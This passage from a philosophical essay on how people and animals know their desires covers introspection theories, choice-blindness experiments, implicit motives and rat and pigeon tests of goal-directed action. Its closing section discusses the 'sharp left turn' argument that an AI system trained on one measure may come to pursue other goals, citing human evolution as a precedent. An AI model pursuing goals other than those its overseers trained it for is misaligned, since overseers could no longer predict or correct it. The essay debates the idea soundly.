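Unlike the rule for desire, the corresponding rule for belief, "If *p*, believe that you believe that *p*", can't mislead anyone, because whoever applies it already believes that *p*. In Byrne's example, he is lying miserably on the sofa and knows that a bike ride would be pleasant and cheer him up, but he doesn't want to go. He doesn't mistakenly conclude that he wants to, because the rule has an exception for when a person intends to do something incompatible that he thinks neither desirable nor better overall. He intends to stay on the sofa although there is little to be said for it, so he concludes that he doesn't want to ride. Byrne claims only that people mostly want what they find desirable, which is enough to make the rule mostly right.

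The envious woman is a harder case for this account. Byrne adds that people know what they don't want by following a matching rule, which is to believe that they don't want an option if it is undesirable. If she asks herself whether she wants to damage a colleague's career out of spite, she will presumably find the idea repugnant and conclude that she doesn't. The method that works well for restaurants would then lead her to sincerely deny the desire. Byrne could reply that he never said it was the only method. He could also say that a repugnant option can be desirable in his sense if it would be pleasant, as a cigarette is to a smoker who wishes she didn't smoke. But to judge the option desirable in that sense, the woman would first have to notice that her colleague's failure would please her.

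Webber (2016) objects that Moran's model can apply to desire only if people already have some other way of knowing their desires. For example, someone choosing a restaurant may need to know whether he is in the mood for curry before he can say which option is desirable. Byrne answers a similar charge of circularity by looking at what people consider when they make decisions. When he wonders whether to join a discussion in the department lounge, he asks whether the others would applaud his remarks or whether he might commit an embarrassing fallacy, not whether he wants to join in. This is a good reply for many decisions, but it seems weaker for the restaurant example.

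### Inferring a desire from one's own reactions

Lawlor thinks people often have to use evidence to find out what they want, and that only they can observe some of this evidence. In her example, Katherine is watching her young son sleep when the words "have another" run through her head, and she wonders whether she wants a second child. Over the following weeks she lingers over memories of holding a newborn, and feels something like envy when an acquaintance announces a pregnancy. She tries saying "I want another child" to herself and notices whether she resists it. She may also keep the old baby clothes for a while, to see what it is like to live as someone who wants another child.

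Katherine can be wrong about what she wants because she is looking for the best explanation of what goes through her mind. She might notice that all her daydreams are about a child exactly like the one she has, and conclude that she wants to relive her son's infancy. According to Lawlor, two signs suggest that a person has identified her desire. The desire explains why she keeps imagining the same things, and her daydreams change once she accepts it, so that Katherine stops asking "do I want this?" and starts asking how she might manage it. Neither sign is conclusive, because some people find not knowing so uncomfortable that they settle on the first answer and then arrange their lives to fit it.

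Sydney Shoemaker's theory leaves less room for such mistakes. He holds that a rational person who has the concept of desire and wants something will say yes to "Do you want it?" if she would say yes to "Shall I give it to you?" Lawlor finds this plausible for a cool drink but not for having one's mother-in-law move in. A defender of Shoemaker could say that Katherine has no desire either way until she reaches an answer. That may be true of some people in her position, but it doesn't fit Katherine's sense that there is already something for her to find out.

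Peter Carruthers went much further in 2011, arguing that people infer nearly all their own attitudes with the same ability they use to interpret other people. In his view, they have more evidence about themselves, including inner speech, mental images and bodily feelings, but they cannot observe the attitudes directly. Because the interpretation is quick and unconscious, it feels like direct knowledge. The envious woman feels pleased when the committee rejects her colleague's project, and takes the feeling for relief about the budget. If he is right, this is an ordinary mistake of interpretation, which an observer who knew about her feeling could also make.

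### Partly deciding what one wants

Sometimes there may be no definite fact about which of two things a person wants more. Baker, in *The Verdictive Organization of Desire*, asks what he is trying to find out when he stands in a record shop and wonders whether he wants a CD more than he wants to keep his fifteen dollars. The stronger desire would naturally be the one that moves him more and feels more intense, but one desire can move a person more while another feels more intense. A woman might be delighted to find her office clean but do nothing to clean it, and then walk through the rain for a cup of coffee that she will barely enjoy. Baker has no clear idea which of the two she wants more. How strongly a desire moves someone also varies with advertisements and other trivial features of the situation, and it is hard to compare the intensity of different kinds of feeling, such as pride in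 finishing a marathon and pleasure at the chance to watch television.

Baker compares a person in this position to a judge. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart pointed out that a law banning vehicles from a park doesn't settle whether skateboards count. A judge who rules that they do may think she is only reporting what the law means, but her ruling helps to make it true that they count, because police and other judges will follow it. Similarly, if Katherine concludes that she wants a second child more than she wants her free time, she will tend to plan for one and resist temptations that get in the way. Those tendencies are part of wanting the child more, so her conclusion helps to make itself true, even though it felt to her like a discovery.

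Such a judgement can still be false. One desire may already be clearly stronger than the other, or the person may be too weak-willed or inconsistent for her conclusion to affect what she does. So the envious woman can't make budgets her real concern just by deciding that they are. If she goes on opposing her colleague's cheapest projects, her judgement was false. Baker's account applies best to people whose desires were unsettled before they asked themselves what they wanted, and who therefore had no existing answer to get wrong.

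### Explaining a choice among identical stockings

Writers often confuse three results of experiments on self-knowledge. A person may have a desire she doesn't know about. She may know what she wants but not what caused her to want it or to act on it. Or she may invent a reason that played no part in her choice. Only the first case is like that of the envious woman.

In 1977 Nisbett and Wilson described a study in which interviewers, posing as consumer researchers in a shop, showed 52 people four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked which was the best quality and why. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked directly whether it might have mattered, nearly everyone denied it, usually "with a worried glance at the interviewer". A study with 378 people and four different nightgowns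 also showed a preference for the right. Nisbett and Wilson found the effect by accident, while trying and failing to influence people with smells.

On the usual reading, these shoppers didn't know that a pair's position had influenced their choice. They had no secret desire for things on the right, and the interviewers had asked them about quality, not about what they wanted. It also isn't clear that they invented their reasons. The pairs were identical, so none was better made, but one may have seemed better to someone who handled them all.

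In a 2014 critical review of research on unconscious influences, Ben Newell and David Shanks questioned even the claim about causes. Suppose a shopper works from left to right, comparing each pair of stockings with the best so far, and switches unless the new pair seems worse. If the pairs are identical, she will tend to end up with the last one. She is choosing by quality, and position matters only because it determines the order in which she looks. So she is more or less right to deny that she chose the pair for its position. Nisbett and Wilson had themselves suggested that the habit of shopping around might explain the effect, and they conceded that some people may have denied that position influenced them to avoid looking foolish.

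*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. A shopper might be able to tell by introspection that she is comparing textures, but not what made her prefer one. Answering a question about the choice afterwards also takes memory and reasoning, so a wrong answer need not be a failure of introspection. This is a fair defence of introspection, but it gives less support to asking people about their motives, because a question like "Why did you vote against him?" is about causes, and people usually answer it after the vote.

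Other experiments in the same article are harder to explain away. In one, 81 students memorized pairs of words, some of which Nisbett and Wilson had chosen to bring particular answers to mind. After learning "ocean–moon", for example, students were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of target answers rose from 10% to 20%. When asked why they had given an answer, students hardly ever mentioned the word pairs, although nearly all could remember them. Instead, they said things like "My mother uses Tide." That may well have been part of the explanation, since a student who had never heard of Tide could not have named it. So the students left out a cause without necessarily making anything up.

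Another experiment comes closer to the envious woman's situation. Half the students watched an interview in which a teacher with a European accent behaved warmly, and half watched one in which he behaved coldly. Those who saw the cold version rated his appearance, mannerisms and accent as more irritating, although these were essentially the same in both versions. They said that disliking these features had lowered their opinion of him, when in fact their low opinion of him had made them dislike the features. The envious woman may likewise think that she dislikes her colleague's projects because they are expensive, when they seem expensive to her because she dislikes him. But the students knew that they disliked the teacher, and were mistaken about cause and effect.

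Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people make such mistakes because they consult a theory about what usually influences behaviour. In several of the studies, people who only read a description of the situation made predictions that closely matched what the participants had said about themselves. If participants had been observing the causes of their own behaviour, they should have identified those causes more accurately than people who had nothing to observe. Nisbett and Wilson had looked for situations in which people would be wrong, so the experiments don't show how often people are wrong in general. They add, though, that their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports.

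### Defending a choice one did not make

The clearest evidence that people invent reasons for their choices comes from an experiment that used a conjuring trick. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. On some trials the experimenter then handed them the photograph and asked why they had chosen it, but on three of these trials he secretly gave them the other photograph.

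Participants noticed only 46 of the 354 times (13%) that the face they had chosen was switched for the other one. The figure rises to at most 26% if it includes those who said afterwards that they had noticed something. Participants did no better when the two faces were less alike. Even those who had unlimited time to look at dissimilar faces noticed no more than 27% of the switches at the time. Johansson and colleagues call this choice blindness. Independent raters found no difference in emotion, detail or confidence between the explanations people gave for their real choices and those they gave for switched ones.

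Some explanations must have been invented. If someone chose a photograph of a blonde woman but says she chose it for the dark hair, she is describing the photograph now in her hand. Other explanations clearly referred to the original choice, as when someone holding a picture of a solemn face said she had liked the smile. Many were too general to classify, since a remark about a nice nose could apply to either woman. So the experiment shows that people can invent reasons without realizing it, but not that they always do.

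Petter Johansson told the BPS Research Digest that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that participants noticed the switch but were too polite to say so. Participants may also have cared so little which of two strangers was prettier that they hardly had a preference to forget. The same team therefore tried the trick on shoppers, with pairs of jams and teas. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall, 2010) reports that shoppers who tasted or smelled their supposed choice a second time detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

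The participants knew which face or jam they preferred when they chose it, so these results aren't evidence of an unknown desire. Their acceptance of the other one suggests that the preference was weak or short-lived, or that they relied on the experimenter to keep track of it. A shopper who is content with grapefruit jam after choosing cinnamon-apple may have just wanted some nice jam, much as Fido would be happy with any similar bone. A parent collecting a child from school, by contrast, wants that particular child, and Johansson and colleagues don't doubt that people can have very specific intentions.

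In a related experiment, *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found the opposite mistake. People confidently rejected a face they had wanted if they had reached it by the wrong movement, and rejecting it changed what they preferred later. This fits Baker's idea that a judgement about what one wants can help make the desire match it, even if the judgement is false at first. Asking people to explain a switched choice may therefore change the preferences the experimenter is trying to measure.

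### Wanting a drink more without feeling different

In *Unconscious Affective Reactions to Masked Happy Versus Angry Faces Influence Consumption Behavior*, Winkielman, Berridge and Wilbarger (2005) tested whether an unnoticed cue can change how much people want something. In their first study, 39 students rated their thirst and then sorted neutral faces into men and women. Before each one, a happy, angry or neutral face appeared for 16 milliseconds. When the students later had to say which of two faces had flashed up, they were right 51.6% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

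After eight such trials, each student could pour and drink as much of a lemon-lime drink as he or she liked. The happy faces made a difference only to those who were already thirsty. The estimates for a student well above average in thirst were:

| Faces shown | Poured | Drunk |
|---|---|---|
| Angry | 37 ml | 12 ml |
| Neutral | 58 ml | 29 ml |
| Happy | 79 ml | 46 ml |

The students reported no change in how pleasant or aroused they felt, even when they answered immediately after the faces.

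In a second study, 29 students took a single sip and then rated the drink. Thirsty students who had seen happy faces wanted about half a cup more, while those who had seen angry faces wanted only a sip or two. Thirsty students who rated the drink straight away would pay 38 cents for a can after happy faces and 10 cents after angry ones. But the faces didn't affect how delicious the students said the drink was, and a questionnaire covering 20 feelings again detected no change in mood.

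The students thus wanted more of the drink without reporting that they liked it more. Kent Berridge, one of the experimenters, is known for arguing that wanting and liking depend on partly separate processes in the brain. Something similar may happen to the person in Baker's paper who, when tired, keeps checking his email although it brings no satisfaction. If wanting can increase without liking, someone who works out what he wants by asking what he would enjoy will sometimes be wrong.

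But the students in the second study could say they wanted more, so they were aware of the desire but not of what had strengthened it. Winkielman and colleagues also claim that the faces produced an emotional reaction that the students did not feel. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett disagrees. In *Affective realism*, a page of notes to *How Emotions Are Made*, she says people in such experiments do feel something, but are unaware of where it comes from and how it affects them. On her view, a thirsty student might experience the feeling as a fact about the drink. That would explain why he offers more money for it, though we would then expect him to call it more delicious too.

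The results need confirmation. Each study had few participants, and fewer still who were thirsty. When Winkielman and colleagues repeated the procedure on the same students with faces showing the opposite expression, they found no significant effect. They suggest the students had got used to the faces, which is possible. But other researchers have failed to reproduce several well-known effects of subtle cues on behaviour, even with large samples, so a striking result from 39 students is weak evidence by itself.

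### Motives that show in stories

Psychologists who study implicit motives make a claim much closer to the idea of an unknown desire. *Stability of and Changes in Implicit Motives* describes these motives as lasting preferences for certain kinds of reward, which people can't readily observe in themselves. In a group discussion, for example, one person may be happiest when she influences the others, and another when he makes friends. Because people may not know this about themselves, researchers have them make up stories instead of asking them directly.

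In a study of fathers, *Implicit Motives and Men's Perceived Constraint in Fatherhood*, men looked at six pictures for ten seconds each, including one of a ship's captain and one of a couple by a river. They had four minutes to write a story about each picture. Coders then used a manual to score the stories. They scored affiliation whenever a character expressed warm feelings for someone, did something friendly or was sad about a separation, for example if the captain missed his wife. They scored power whenever a character was concerned with influencing others, for example if the captain bullied a passenger into changing his plans. The method assumes that an ambiguous picture arouses the writer's own needs, which then shape the story.

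According to *The added value of implicit motives for management research*, implicit motives predict spontaneous behaviour and effort, while the motives people report on questionnaires predict their considered judgements and deliberate choices. Joachim Brunstein and Clemens Schmitt measured the implicit motive to achieve with a reaction-time test instead of stories. They found that it predicted how hard people tried to improve at a task, but the motive to achieve that people reported did not.

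Implicit and explicit measures of motives hardly agree. Köllner and Schultheiss (2014), in *Meta-analytic evidence of low convergence between implicit and explicit measures*, combined 56 samples with 6,151 people and found an overall correlation of 0.13, where 1 would mean that the measures ranked people identically and 0 that they were unrelated. Either measure therefore accounts for less than 2% of the variation in the other. The correlation was 0.14 for achievement, 0.12 for affiliation and 0.04 for power, and the true value for power could easily be zero. *New meta-analysis*, an announcement from their laboratory, HuMAN-Lab, adds that even these small correlations may be too high, because researchers may have published their results selectively.

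The obvious objection is that the stories are an unreliable measure. If a person's score depends largely on chance, it will not agree with anything. Psychologists can estimate how much this matters by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities, where 1 is perfectly reliable. Suppose the stories have a reliability of only 0.4 and the questionnaire 0.8. A correlation of 0.13 would then become

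0.13 / √(0.4 × 0.8) ≈ 0.23,

which is still low. So unreliability alone probably doesn't explain the gap. A more serious problem is that different tests of implicit motives also agree poorly with one another. Some of them, at least, must be measuring something else, and it is hard to know which. Defenders reply that people vary their stories on purpose, so that someone who has just written about power may turn to friendship. That may excuse some inconsistency within a set of stories, but it doesn't explain why different tests disagree.

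Even if the stories measure a lasting preference, the low correlation doesn't show that people are wrong about what they want. A questionnaire may record real ambitions that a person acts on when she thinks about it. A woman might truthfully say that she wants to lead her department, get the job and find that she doesn't enjoy telling people what to do. She knew she wanted the job, but not that she would be happier without it. A general liking for influence also isn't a desire for anything in particular, so we can infer little from a high score for power about what someone wants from tomorrow's meeting.

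The envious woman's stories would not tell us much about her either, since a tendency across thousands of people has many exceptions. An observer would learn more from her votes. If she cares about budgets, she should support her colleague's cheap projects and oppose other people's expensive ones. If she opposes his projects whatever they cost, something else is influencing her. Dislike alone might explain this, by making everything he proposes look bad to her, just as the cold teacher's accent sounded bad to the students. But suppose she loses her seat on the committee and starts withholding information that he needs. When he gets the information elsewhere, she recommends a rival for his post, and once he has been dismissed she loses interest in the department's budget. It would then be hard to explain her behavior without saying that she wanted him to fail, however sincerely she denied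 it.

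## Experiments that test whether an animal acts for a goal

To learn why a rat presses a lever when it can't tell us, an experimenter can change what the lever does, or how much the rat likes what comes out, and see whether the pressing changes. The envious woman's behaviour was likewise most informative after her circumstances changed.

Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, restate a rule that they first proposed in 1990. According to the rule, an animal's action deserves an explanation in terms of belief and desire only if experiments show that it depends on two states:

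- a belief that the action gives the animal access to some outcome
- a desire for that outcome

The animal's desire and belief must also combine rationally. A rat that wants pellets and believes that pressing a lever brings them should press it. If the rat stops wanting pellets, or learns that pressing makes no difference to whether they arrive, it should press less.

The rule applies to particular actions, so a rat might press a lever because it wants food but approach the food tray automatically, much as a person blinks at a puff of air. Each of the two standard tests changes either the belief or the desire and tries to leave the other alone. This partly answers the problem that Fido's pawing fits a desire for a bone and a desire for cool earth equally well. Changing the belief and the desire separately rules out some of the possible pairs, provided the experimenter is right about which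 one has changed.

### Outcome devaluation

Outcome devaluation lowers the value of an outcome and checks whether the animal then works less for it. Griffiths, Morris and Balleine (2014), in *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits*, describe a version that Bernard Balleine and Anthony Dickinson used with rats. A typical experiment goes like this:

1. A rat learns to press a lever for food pellets and to pull a chain for a sugar solution.
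2. The experimenter lets the rat eat pellets until it has had enough of them. The sugar solution keeps its appeal.
3. The rat can use both the lever and the chain, but neither of them delivers anything.

In Balleine and Dickinson's experiment, the rats clearly preferred the action that had earned the food they had not just eaten.

The last stage provides much stronger evidence of a goal because the lever no longer delivers pellets. If it did, a rat without any goal could press, get a pellet it no longer enjoyed, and gradually press less because pressing had become unrewarding. Without pellets, the rat can't learn this way during the test, and it has never before pressed the lever and received a pellet it didn't want. To favour the chain from the start, it has to combine two things it learned separately: that the lever brings pellets, and that it no longer likes them.

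In this field, a habit is a link between a situation and a response. Food that follows the response strengthens the link, but the link contains no information about the food. A rat with a habit presses because it is in front of the lever, so a large meal of pellets shouldn't make it favour the chain.

Using two foods helps rule out the possibility that a full rat works less because it is sleepy or has little interest in any food. In that case, it should work less at both actions.

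An experiment with people shows why it matters to withhold the outcome during the test. Morris, Cyrzon and colleagues (2018), in *Impairments in action–outcome learning in schizophrenia*, had participants tilt an on-screen vending machine left for one snack and right for another (M&Ms and crackers). Participants then watched a four-minute film of one of the snacks infested with cockroaches. They were told that they would have to eat whatever they earned, but no snacks appeared on the screen for the first 30 seconds. During that time, the choices of 16 people with schizophrenia did not reflect the film. They adjusted their choices once snacks began to appear. If the machine had delivered snacks from the start, the experimenters could easily have missed the difference between these participants and healthy ones.

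The people who failed this test presumably had no wish to eat cockroaches. They had trouble using what they knew about the snack to choose an action. So when an animal fails, we can conclude that its desire isn't controlling the action, but it may still have the desire.

Repetition can also turn a goal-directed action into a habit. Mannella, Gurney and Baldassarre (2013), in *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals*, note that when animals repeat an action many times in constant conditions, the action tends to become insensitive to the value of its outcome. A rat might therefore press for pellets early in training and from habit later, though its movements look the same. Fido's trips to the fence could likewise outlast his interest in bones, and someone who watched him every day might not notice.

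### Contingency degradation

The other test leaves the food as attractive as before but makes the action pointless, by also giving the food away. Psychologists measure how far an action makes a difference to an outcome by comparing how likely the outcome is with and without the action:

ΔP = P(O|A) − P(O|not A)

ΔP is the probability of the outcome O when the animal performs the action A, written P(O|A), minus its probability when the animal doesn't, written P(O|not A). Suppose that a rat has a 0.2 chance of getting a pellet in any second when it presses a lever, and no chance otherwise. Then ΔP = 0.2 − 0 = 0.2, and a rat that wants pellets has a reason to press. If the experimenter adds a 0.2 chance of a pellet in each second when the rat doesn't press, ΔP falls to 0.2 − 0.2 = 0. If free pellets become more likely than earned ones, ΔP is negative, and the rat gets fewer pellets by pressing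 than by not pressing.

In one test, a rat that has learned to press a lever for food pellets also starts getting them for free. Pellets still follow presses as often as before, so they should go on strengthening a habit of pressing. Only a rat sensitive to what pressing achieves has a reason to stop. Balleine and Dickinson trained rats to press a lever and pull a chain for different foods, then gave them one of the foods whether or not they acted. The rats cut back on the action that had earned that food but not on the other.

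However, rats that eat a lot of free pellets might get tired of them and press less because their desire has changed. Experiments that use money largely avoid this problem.

Vaghi, Cardinal and colleagues (2019), in *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation*, tested 27 people with obsessive-compulsive disorder and 27 healthy people. Participants could press the space bar or leave it alone. In each second they had some chance of winning 25 pence, which depended on whether they had pressed. The chances changed every two minutes. At the end of each two-minute block, participants rated the effect of pressing on a scale from −100, if it always prevented the reward, to 100, if it always caused it. The averages for three of the blocks were:

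| Chance of reward after a press | Chance without a press | ΔP | Presses per second, healthy | Presses per second, patients | Rating, healthy | Rating, patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 56 | 54 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 22 | 33 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 10 | 8 |

Healthy participants pressed less than half as often when free money had made pressing pointless. The patients cut back less. Across all the blocks where ΔP was 0.3, they pressed significantly more than the healthy participants. They also pressed more when ΔP was 0, although that difference could be due to chance. Yet their ratings followed the true contingencies about as well as the healthy participants' ratings did.

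The patients could therefore keep pressing while correctly saying that it made little difference. Their words were a better guide to their beliefs than their actions were, which is the reverse of the envious woman's case. A rat that keeps pressing after the food has become free might know as well as these patients did that pressing is useless, but it can't give ratings that would show this.

Healthy people did not stop entirely either. In one block, they had a 0.6 chance of a reward if they did nothing and no chance if they pressed, but they still pressed once every five seconds on average. They may have been checking whether the rule had changed, which would make sense because it often did. An animal that keeps responding might also be exploring, so the relevant measure in this test is how far its responding falls.

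### What a thirsty rat has to learn

*The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* (Burton and Balleine, 2022) reviews evidence that thirst does not automatically make a rat want a sugar solution more. Hungry rats learned to press a lever and pull a chain, one for food pellets and the other for a sucrose solution. The experimenters then made them thirsty. Rats that had already had a chance to drink the sucrose while thirsty worked harder for it. Thirst did not change how the other rats worked.

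Psychologists call this incentive learning. It also happens when other needs change. Rats that learned to press a lever for food while hungry don't immediately press less when they are full, and rats that learned while well fed don't immediately press more when they are hungry. They first have to eat the food in their new state. Rats that associate a food with illness likewise have to taste it again before they work less for it. Burton and Balleine report similar findings for warmth and sex. Overfeeding works at once in the devaluation test because the rat tastes the pellets while it is filling up on them.

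These findings suggest that an animal can have a bodily need without yet desiring what would meet it. A shortage of water doesn't by itself make a rat work harder for sucrose. The rat first has to learn, by drinking sucrose while thirsty, that it is worth having in that state. On Burton and Balleine's account, the rat feels an emotional response to the drink and associates that response with the drink's taste and other sensory qualities. This learning then affects how hard the rat works for the drink.

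According to Burton and Balleine, a change in hunger or thirst can affect a habit more directly than a goal-directed action, without any new experience of the outcome. So if an animal starts working harder as soon as it becomes hungry, that isn't good evidence that it is working for the food. It is better evidence of a goal if thirst doesn't change a rat's behavior until the rat has tasted the sucrose while thirsty.

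The experiment doesn't rule out that the thirsty rat already wants relief from its thirst and only lacks the belief that sucrose would provide it, because a drink could supply a missing belief as easily as a missing desire. But Burton and Balleine also cite experiments in which food-deprived rat pups did not look for food unless they had previously eaten while deprived. The same was true of water. If the desire for relief didn't have to be learned, we might expect a deprived pup at least to search. One could reply that the pup didn't know what to search for, but then it is unclear how its desire for relief differs from simple discomfort.

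The rat experiments make it more plausible that a newborn baby crying for milk has no desire until it learns what relieves its discomfort. They also suggest that a thirsty dog goes to the pond partly because it has drunk water when thirsty before.

A rat will keep working for food that it may no longer enjoy until it has eaten while full. People can also want things without liking them, but they can often revise a desire without direct experience. For example, healthy participants in the vending machine experiment were put off by an infested snack without having to eat it.

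### Pigeons that peck away their food

In 1968 Brown and Jenkins lit up a disc, known as a key, on the wall of a pigeon's cage shortly before grain arrived. The grain came whatever the bird did. *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* reports that 68 of 70 pigeons nevertheless pecked the key within 160 trials, and most began between the 20th and 40th trials.

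Williams and Williams then switched to what psychologists call an omission schedule, in which a peck turned off the light and cancelled the grain. Most of the birds pecked less than before but didn't stop, and so lost a good deal of food (Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi 2014, *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons*).

Heyes and Dickinson present a record of one such pigeon over 40 trials. It went through the following cycle twice:

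1. The light has always come before food, so the pigeon pecks it.
2. Each peck cancels the food, so the light is no longer a sign of food, and the pigeon gradually stops pecking.
3. Once the pigeon has stopped, food follows the light again.
4. The light becomes attractive again, and the pigeon goes back to pecking it.

The pigeon always gets food if it holds back and never gets any if it pecks, so ΔP = 0 − 1 = −1, the lowest possible value. Yet when the pigeon holds back, food follows the light again, and it goes back to pecking, because a light that regularly comes before food attracts pecks whatever their effect. Heyes and Dickinson conclude that the pecking does not come from a belief about what pecking achieves.

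The pigeon may still want the grain, but it isn't pecking the key to get it. It is still somewhat sensitive to what its pecks do, however. In *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance*, Schwartz and Williams compared a red key, on which pecking cancelled the food, with a white key, on which pecking had no effect. They found that pigeons were sensitive to the difference, though it did not stop them from pecking.

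Some of the pigeons in these experiments learned to hold back, and a later study by Sanabria and colleagues, with a slightly different procedure, found much less self-defeating pecking. Lesaint and colleagues explain this variation with a computer model in which two systems jointly control each action. One learns what actions lead to and plans accordingly, while the other attaches value to things that come before food, such as the light. A simulated pigeon pecks or holds back depending on how much weight each system has. The model also reproduces the finding that pigeons which can't stop pecking will switch to a harmless key if there is one. They chose the model's settings by hand to fit the results, so it shows only that this explanation could work. If this explanation is right, a pigeon could peck even though it wants the food and knows that pecking cancels it.

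People can have similar trouble. Lesaint and colleagues cite an experiment by Guitart-Masip and colleagues in which many participants found it hard to learn to do nothing in order to get a reward, but we wouldn't infer that they didn't want it.

### Allen and Bekoff's objections

The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff criticized Heyes and Dickinson's proposal in 1995, arguing that no single experiment can show whether an animal's action depends on a belief and a desire, because we can always explain an unwelcome result by changing some other assumption. For example, an experimenter might wrongly assume that thirst alone makes rats want sucrose more. If he makes rats thirsty and they work no harder for sucrose, he might conclude that they aren't acting for a goal, when his mistaken assumption explains the result.

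Heyes and Dickinson had used this example themselves in 1990, and they reply that they never thought a single test could be decisive, only that the tests are useful in practice. They worry more about the opposite mistake. The habit of seeing beliefs and desires everywhere is so strong that, as they put it, "the challenge is to make it go away." Sunflowers turn towards the light and mimosas respond to touch, so a theory that gives no way to rule out explanations by belief and desire would have to allow them for plants too.

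This seems right, but limited in scope. The experiments on thirsty rats show that a failed test can mislead and that further experiments can expose the error. Allen and Bekoff's point rules out treating one failure as final, especially when nobody has checked that the procedure changed the animal's desire.

Allen and Bekoff also proposed that self-defeating behaviour could result from a belief. Wayne Hershberger had studied chicks that had to run away from a bowl of food to reach it. They kept running towards it, but still reached the food about 30% of the time. Allen and Bekoff suggested that this could be enough to sustain a belief that approaching the bowl leads to food. Perhaps the chicks never discovered that retreating worked better. Heyes and Dickinson reply that the pigeon does discover that holding back works, and that this discovery sets it pecking again. Their reply is convincing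 for the pigeon, but it applies to the chicks only if they went through the same cycle.

Allen and Bekoff also objected that the tests neglect animals' evolutionary history and natural surroundings. In *Cognitive Ethology* (Bekoff and Allen 1997), they explain that natural selection shaped animals' abilities in the wild, so researchers should study them in conditions as close to the wild as possible. They complain that Heyes and other critics assume no evidence from the field could be convincing. A pigeon's ancestors presumably never met a light that took away their food when they pecked it, so a pigeon's failure in the laboratory may reveal little about how it normally gets food.

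Heyes and Dickinson reply that natural conditions are the worst place to find out whether an animal is acting rationally or is just well adapted. Evolution has fitted animals so closely to their surroundings that even behaviour without any belief or desire behind it will usually look rational there. A pigeon that automatically pecked at signs of food would do well in most fields. To find out whether the pigeon is being rational, we have to put it where its actions no longer have their usual results.

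The two sides are closer than they seem, because a researcher can break such a connection outdoors as well as in a laboratory. For example, the piping plovers that learned to ignore a harmless person were wild birds facing an unusual intruder. But the animal must be able to learn about the unusual arrangement. Otherwise, its failure might mean only that the problem was too strange.

Allen and Bekoff also argued that a belief or desire can affect behaviour that the animal does not choose as a means to something. A man may blush, for example, because he wants to impress someone. An animal's behaviour might therefore be a sign of a desire even if it fails both tests. Heyes and Dickinson accept that this could happen, but ask how anyone could tell such behaviour apart from behaviour with no belief or desire behind it. Similarly, they say we have no reason to think that a bee's mental map represents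 anything for the bee unless the map can guide behaviour that makes sense in the light of what it represents.

This is a fair demand, but an animal might meet it without passing their tests. Carruthers's desert ant may be an example. It can use the same information to go home or to return to its food, and we can establish this without showing that it has a belief about what walking causes.

### How the rat thinks of the pellet

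A rat that passes both tests has something that works like a belief about the lever and something that works like a desire for pellets, and neither has to resemble a sentence. De Wit and Dickinson (2009) argue in *Associative theories of goal-directed behaviour* that accounts based on associations can capture how people decide by combining beliefs and desires. On one such account, the thought of a goal calls to mind the action that has produced it before. On another, the animal first considers a possible response, which calls to mind its outcome. Functional theories of desire can accept either account, since they define a desire by its causes and effects.

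The tests show less about the content of the desire. When Heyes and Dickinson say that a rat wants O, the letter stands for whatever the experimenter has put in the food tray. The report is transparent, so it leaves open whether the rat thinks of the food as a pellet, as something crunchy that tastes of grain, or as the stuff that comes from the lever.

Devaluation rules out some descriptions of what an animal wants. A rat that has filled up on pellets will still work for sugar solution, so it probably doesn't think of both simply as nourishment. If it did, a large meal of either should make both less attractive. An experimenter could narrow the description further by changing the pellets' flavour or texture and seeing which change affects how hard the rat works.

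Allen (2001), in *Intentionality*, thinks that this kind of evidence could answer Stich. If we knew in detail what dogs can and can't tell apart, we could state a dog's belief about a squirrel at greater length and explicitly cancel whatever the word "squirrel" wrongly suggests, such as that the dog knows squirrels are related to rats. We could say that the rat wants a pellet, meaning something with a certain taste and texture, without implying anything about factories or nutrition.

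This works best for features that an experimenter can vary one at a time. Where several descriptions fit everything the rat does, we need another rule for choosing between them. The choice matters most for cognitively demanding desires. A rat that wants a pellet for its taste and a rat that wants it as a means of staying alive would both press the lever less after pellets had made them ill or begun to arrive for free.

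## Choosing which goal to ascribe when several fit the behaviour

A rat that presses a lever for a food pellet might in theory want the taste of the pellet, its own survival, or reproductive fitness. Reproductive fitness is, roughly, an animal's success in passing on its genes, whether through its own offspring or through relatives who share those genes. Rats that eat leave more offspring than rats that starve, so a rat that wanted fitness would press the lever too. Few people think that rats want fitness, but some seriously defend the claim that humans do.

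### Whether people want reproductive fitness

The dispute arose in arguments about how to train AI systems. Some researchers fear that a system trained to do well by one measure will end up pursuing something else, and they cite human evolution as a precedent. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, an online post that rejects the comparison, quotes a version of the argument by Nate Soares. In it, natural selection favoured apes that passed on their genes, but the apes ate because they were hungry and had sex because they enjoyed it. When their descendants became able to reason about genes, they invented condoms instead of starting to have sex for the sake of their genes.

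The post's author replies that some people obviously do pursue fitness on purpose. Noble families cared greatly about bloodlines and legacies, and "be fruitful and multiply" is an old idea. On this view, people who live for their descendants have always wanted fitness, whatever they called it. The other side says that people want children, sex and status, which used to correlate with fitness but now often don't.

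The author also points out that human beings have been more than 10,000 times as successful as a typical species of great ape. That may matter for the argument about AI, but it isn't evidence of what anyone wants. A species can multiply because its members enjoy sex and love their babies.

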